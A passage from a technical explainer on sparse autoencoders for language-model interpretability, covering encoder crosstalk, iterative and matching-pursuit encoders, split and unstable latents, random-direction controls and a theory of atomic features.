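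Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust the measure more for ruling out bad settings than for finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma, the curve is nearly flat over a wide range, and for JumpReLU SAEs the minimum lies nearer 250 to 300. At k = 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so a single correct setting may not exist. But k is not entirely arbitrary, since JumpReLU SAEs trained on the artificial data settled near 11 active latents over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

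The remaining uncertainty is large by the standard of the table above. For Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and 32,768 features, with random directions and feature values of 1, the normal estimate gives 11 false positives per input at k = 50, about 270 at k = 100 and about 1,460 at k = 200.

### The encoder has crosstalk of its own

The SAE's encoder is a linear readout followed by a ReLU, so its latents pick up crosstalk just as the model's next layer does. But the two read the activations with different vectors. A false positive in the SAE can therefore come from overlap between the model's features, a badly learned encoder row, or both, and the next layer may not make the same error.

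TopK encoders are slightly more flexible, because the cut-off adapts to each input, but they still rank the same linear readings. To go further, an encoder has to correct its first estimate, as the iterative decoders of compressed sensing do. Vompa built such an encoder, IHT-SAE, named after iterative hard thresholding. It starts from the TopK estimate and repeats the correction step of ISTA, which adjusts the estimate to account for the part of the input it does not yet explain. After each correction, it keeps only the k largest entries and sets any negative ones to zero. The size of the correction in each round is learned during training, and each round takes about as much computation as one pass through an ordinary TopK SAE.

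*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) turned matching pursuit into an SAE. Matching pursuit builds its estimate one latent at a time. It finds the direction that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. Once a strong feature has been subtracted, its crosstalk no longer affects the search for weaker ones.

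Vompa compared the designs on the image encoder CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B. Every SAE had a dictionary four times as large as the model's width and used at most 32 latents at a time. The added loss in the table is the increase in the model's prediction error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen: variance explained | Qwen: added loss |
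|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.89% | 0.100 |
| IHT, 4 corrections | 75.1% | 0.029 | 99.89% | 0.098 |
| IHT, 16 corrections | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.88% | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.90% | 0.041 |

Four corrections halved the added loss on CLIP but barely helped on Qwen, where further corrections increased the loss and matching pursuit cut it by more than half. Vompa attributes this to a few latents in the language model with very large values, which matching pursuit removes before they can distort the rest. These values probably also explain why SAEs with almost identical explained variance differ so much in added loss, since a few large values can account for most of the variance.

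Some of the one-step SAE's error therefore comes from the SAE rather than from information missing in the activations. The comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's share of this error, because each SAE also learned its own dictionary.

In vision models, Costa and colleagues found that the directions in their matching-pursuit dictionaries overlapped more than those in standard SAEs, but the latents that fired together on an input overlapped less. An average over the whole dictionary would therefore overstate the crosstalk among features that are active together. Costa and colleagues caution that their method favours hierarchical features and may work poorly for other structures.

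### New combinations of features

An SAE's encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data, so it may fail on new ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial activations. In their simplest example, the training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, and the test data contain features 1 and 3. The task is to tell from the SAE's latents whether feature 1 is above 0.5. Because feature 1 always appeared with feature 2 in training, a classifier can mistakenly rely on feature 2.

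An iterative sparse-recovery algorithm given the true directions passed this kind of test about 97% of the time, even with 10,000 features, so the activations contained the necessary information. SAEs had no consistent advantage over a linear classifier applied directly to the activations, and more training data did not close the gap.

To find the cause, the researchers kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the iterative algorithm. Recovery hardly improved, because many of the learned directions were wrong. A better encoder alone would not supply the directions that the interference formulas need. A classical method, which alternates between estimating the active features and updating the directions, did better on small problems. With up to 500 features, it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for the linear classifier. But with 5,000 features, its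 directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.25 with the true ones.

In text classification on Gemma 2 2B, the classical method reached 95.8%, a linear classifier on the raw activations 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. These tests did not involve new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations from training.

### Split, absorbed and unstable latents

Suppose a model has three perpendicular features, "pet", "dog" and "cat", and "pet" is active whenever one of the others is. An SAE with only two latents for them does best to learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". The general feature has then split into more specific ones, and no latent fires for all pets. In a related failure called absorption, the SAE has a "pet" latent, but it doesn't fire for dogs because the "dog" latent already includes the "pet" direction.

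Both failures distort the inputs to the formulas. A text about a dog activates two features but only one latent, so counting active latents underestimates k. If the latents for "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat" weight their parts equally, their directions overlap by 0.5, although the original features don't overlap. At d = 1,000, the squared overlap is 250 times the value expected for random directions.

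Costa and colleagues observed absorption in an artificial hierarchy of 20 features. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged specific features with general ones. Their matching-pursuit SAE recovered the hierarchy unless related features overlapped strongly.

The result also depends on the random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. TopK SAEs varied more than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

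The unstable latents seem to matter less for reconstruction. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports that stable latents carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. The unstable latents lie in subspaces that recur between runs, so different SAEs may be choosing different axes for the same region of activation space. In such a region, a researcher could measure how many dimensions the latents occupy, but the overlaps between them would change from run to run.

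SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained. A JumpReLU SAE trained by Korznikov and colleagues explained 85% of the variance in a layer of Gemma 2 2B. If the 20 active features in the running example explained 85% of the variance and the remaining 15% were spread evenly over all dimensions, the unexplained part would disturb the readings as much as 3.5 additional active features. The estimate would rise from 20 to about 56 false positives per input. The real residual is probably not spread evenly, so its effect could be larger for some features and smaller for others.

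### SAEs with nearly random directions

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations, how easily people or models can describe its latents, and how well the latents support classification and editing. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores require learned directions by training SAEs in which each latent direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

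| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE held near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

But a cosine of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature it was originally perpendicular to. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Classification from one latent remained as good as with a trained SAE in at least one setting. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

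The controls weaken the case for inferring feature geometry from an SAE. For example, the low crosstalk that Borobia and colleagues found in released SAE weights may partly reflect the random directions that training started from, which also have low crosstalk. The controls do not show that SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of the tests.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and k. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK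 recovered 99.9%, but the other three recovered almost none.

In the version with equally common features, basis pursuit would need about 139 dimensions by Donoho and Tanner's formula to find 20 active features out of 3,200, or about 117 if the values were constrained to be non-negative. With 100 dimensions, even a decoder with perfect directions would often fail. TopK's success shows that an SAE can sometimes learn the directions anyway. Gemma would be less crowded if its true numbers were close to Korznikov and colleagues' settings of 73,728 latents with 160 active at once. Basis pursuit would then need about 1,110 dimensions by the same formula, and Gemma has 2,304.

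### The theory of atomic features

SAEs could disagree with one another even if a model has one true set of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give conditions under which such a set of "atomic features" exists and SAEs recover part of it. The theory assumes that every activation vector is a sum of at most k feature directions, each multiplied by a nonnegative value. It also assumes that no combination of up to 2k directions comes close to cancelling, which is the lower bound in the restricted isometry property.

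Their uniqueness theorem also requires that every set of k features occur together in the data, with values that vary enough to fill the space those features span. No other dictionary can then describe all the activations exactly with the same size and the same k, or with a smaller k. A smaller dictionary must use at least 2k features on some inputs.

The intuition comes from choosing words. Someone who often sees a tree beside a pavement could invent one word for the pair and drop the word "tree". To describe a tree on its own, they would then need the new word and another meaning "without the pavement". If every combination occurs, such shortcuts add more words than they remove.

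A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. If training comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, the SAE recovers each feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The theorem assumes that k is set correctly and that any two features sometimes occur apart. A third theorem allows features to form a hierarchy. In that case, an SAE can identify when each feature is active even if the feature's direction is not unique.

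The guarantee for small dictionaries is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i² and the unknown constant is 1, a dictionary with 131,072 latents is guaranteed to recover only about 360 features. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features in simulations.

Three predictions were tested on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents.

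- **Different sizes:** About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a close match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in each of the five larger SAEs.
- **Different training data:** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched between SAEs trained on different collections of text. For principal components, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.
- **Hierarchies:** General and specific features were both easiest to find in the two largest dictionaries.

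Splitting can reverse in larger SAEs. With 2,048 latents, a latent for words beginning with "a" fired on only 24% of the words beginning with "ab", because another latent covered most of them. With 131,072 latents, it fired on 95%. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had the same k (the number of latents active at once) as the largest one, so the main cause was a k that was too low. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning.

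These results don't necessarily conflict with the instability between random seeds. The theory predicts that common features will be stable but allows rare ones to vary, and Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist. A dictionary with 131,000 latents contains many rare ones, so two runs could share only 30% of their latents and still agree on most of the common features.

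The conditions are still hard to meet. In the running example, there are 4 × 10⁸¹ sets of 20 features, far more than any collection of texts could contain, and many features in language nearly always occur together or never do. The theory also does not provide the values of m and k. Counting the features that persist across SAEs gives a lower bound on m. For one of the embedding models, this bound is about 3,000 when counted from its 4,096-latent SAE, but the count keeps rising with larger dictionaries. The theorem about small dictionaries assumes that k is known.

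The overlaps were also still changing as the dictionary grew. For latents that detect words beginning with "a", the median cosine between directions fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072, so even these two large dictionaries would give very different estimates of crosstalk. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the predictions on the hidden layers of a language model, where the interference formulas would apply.
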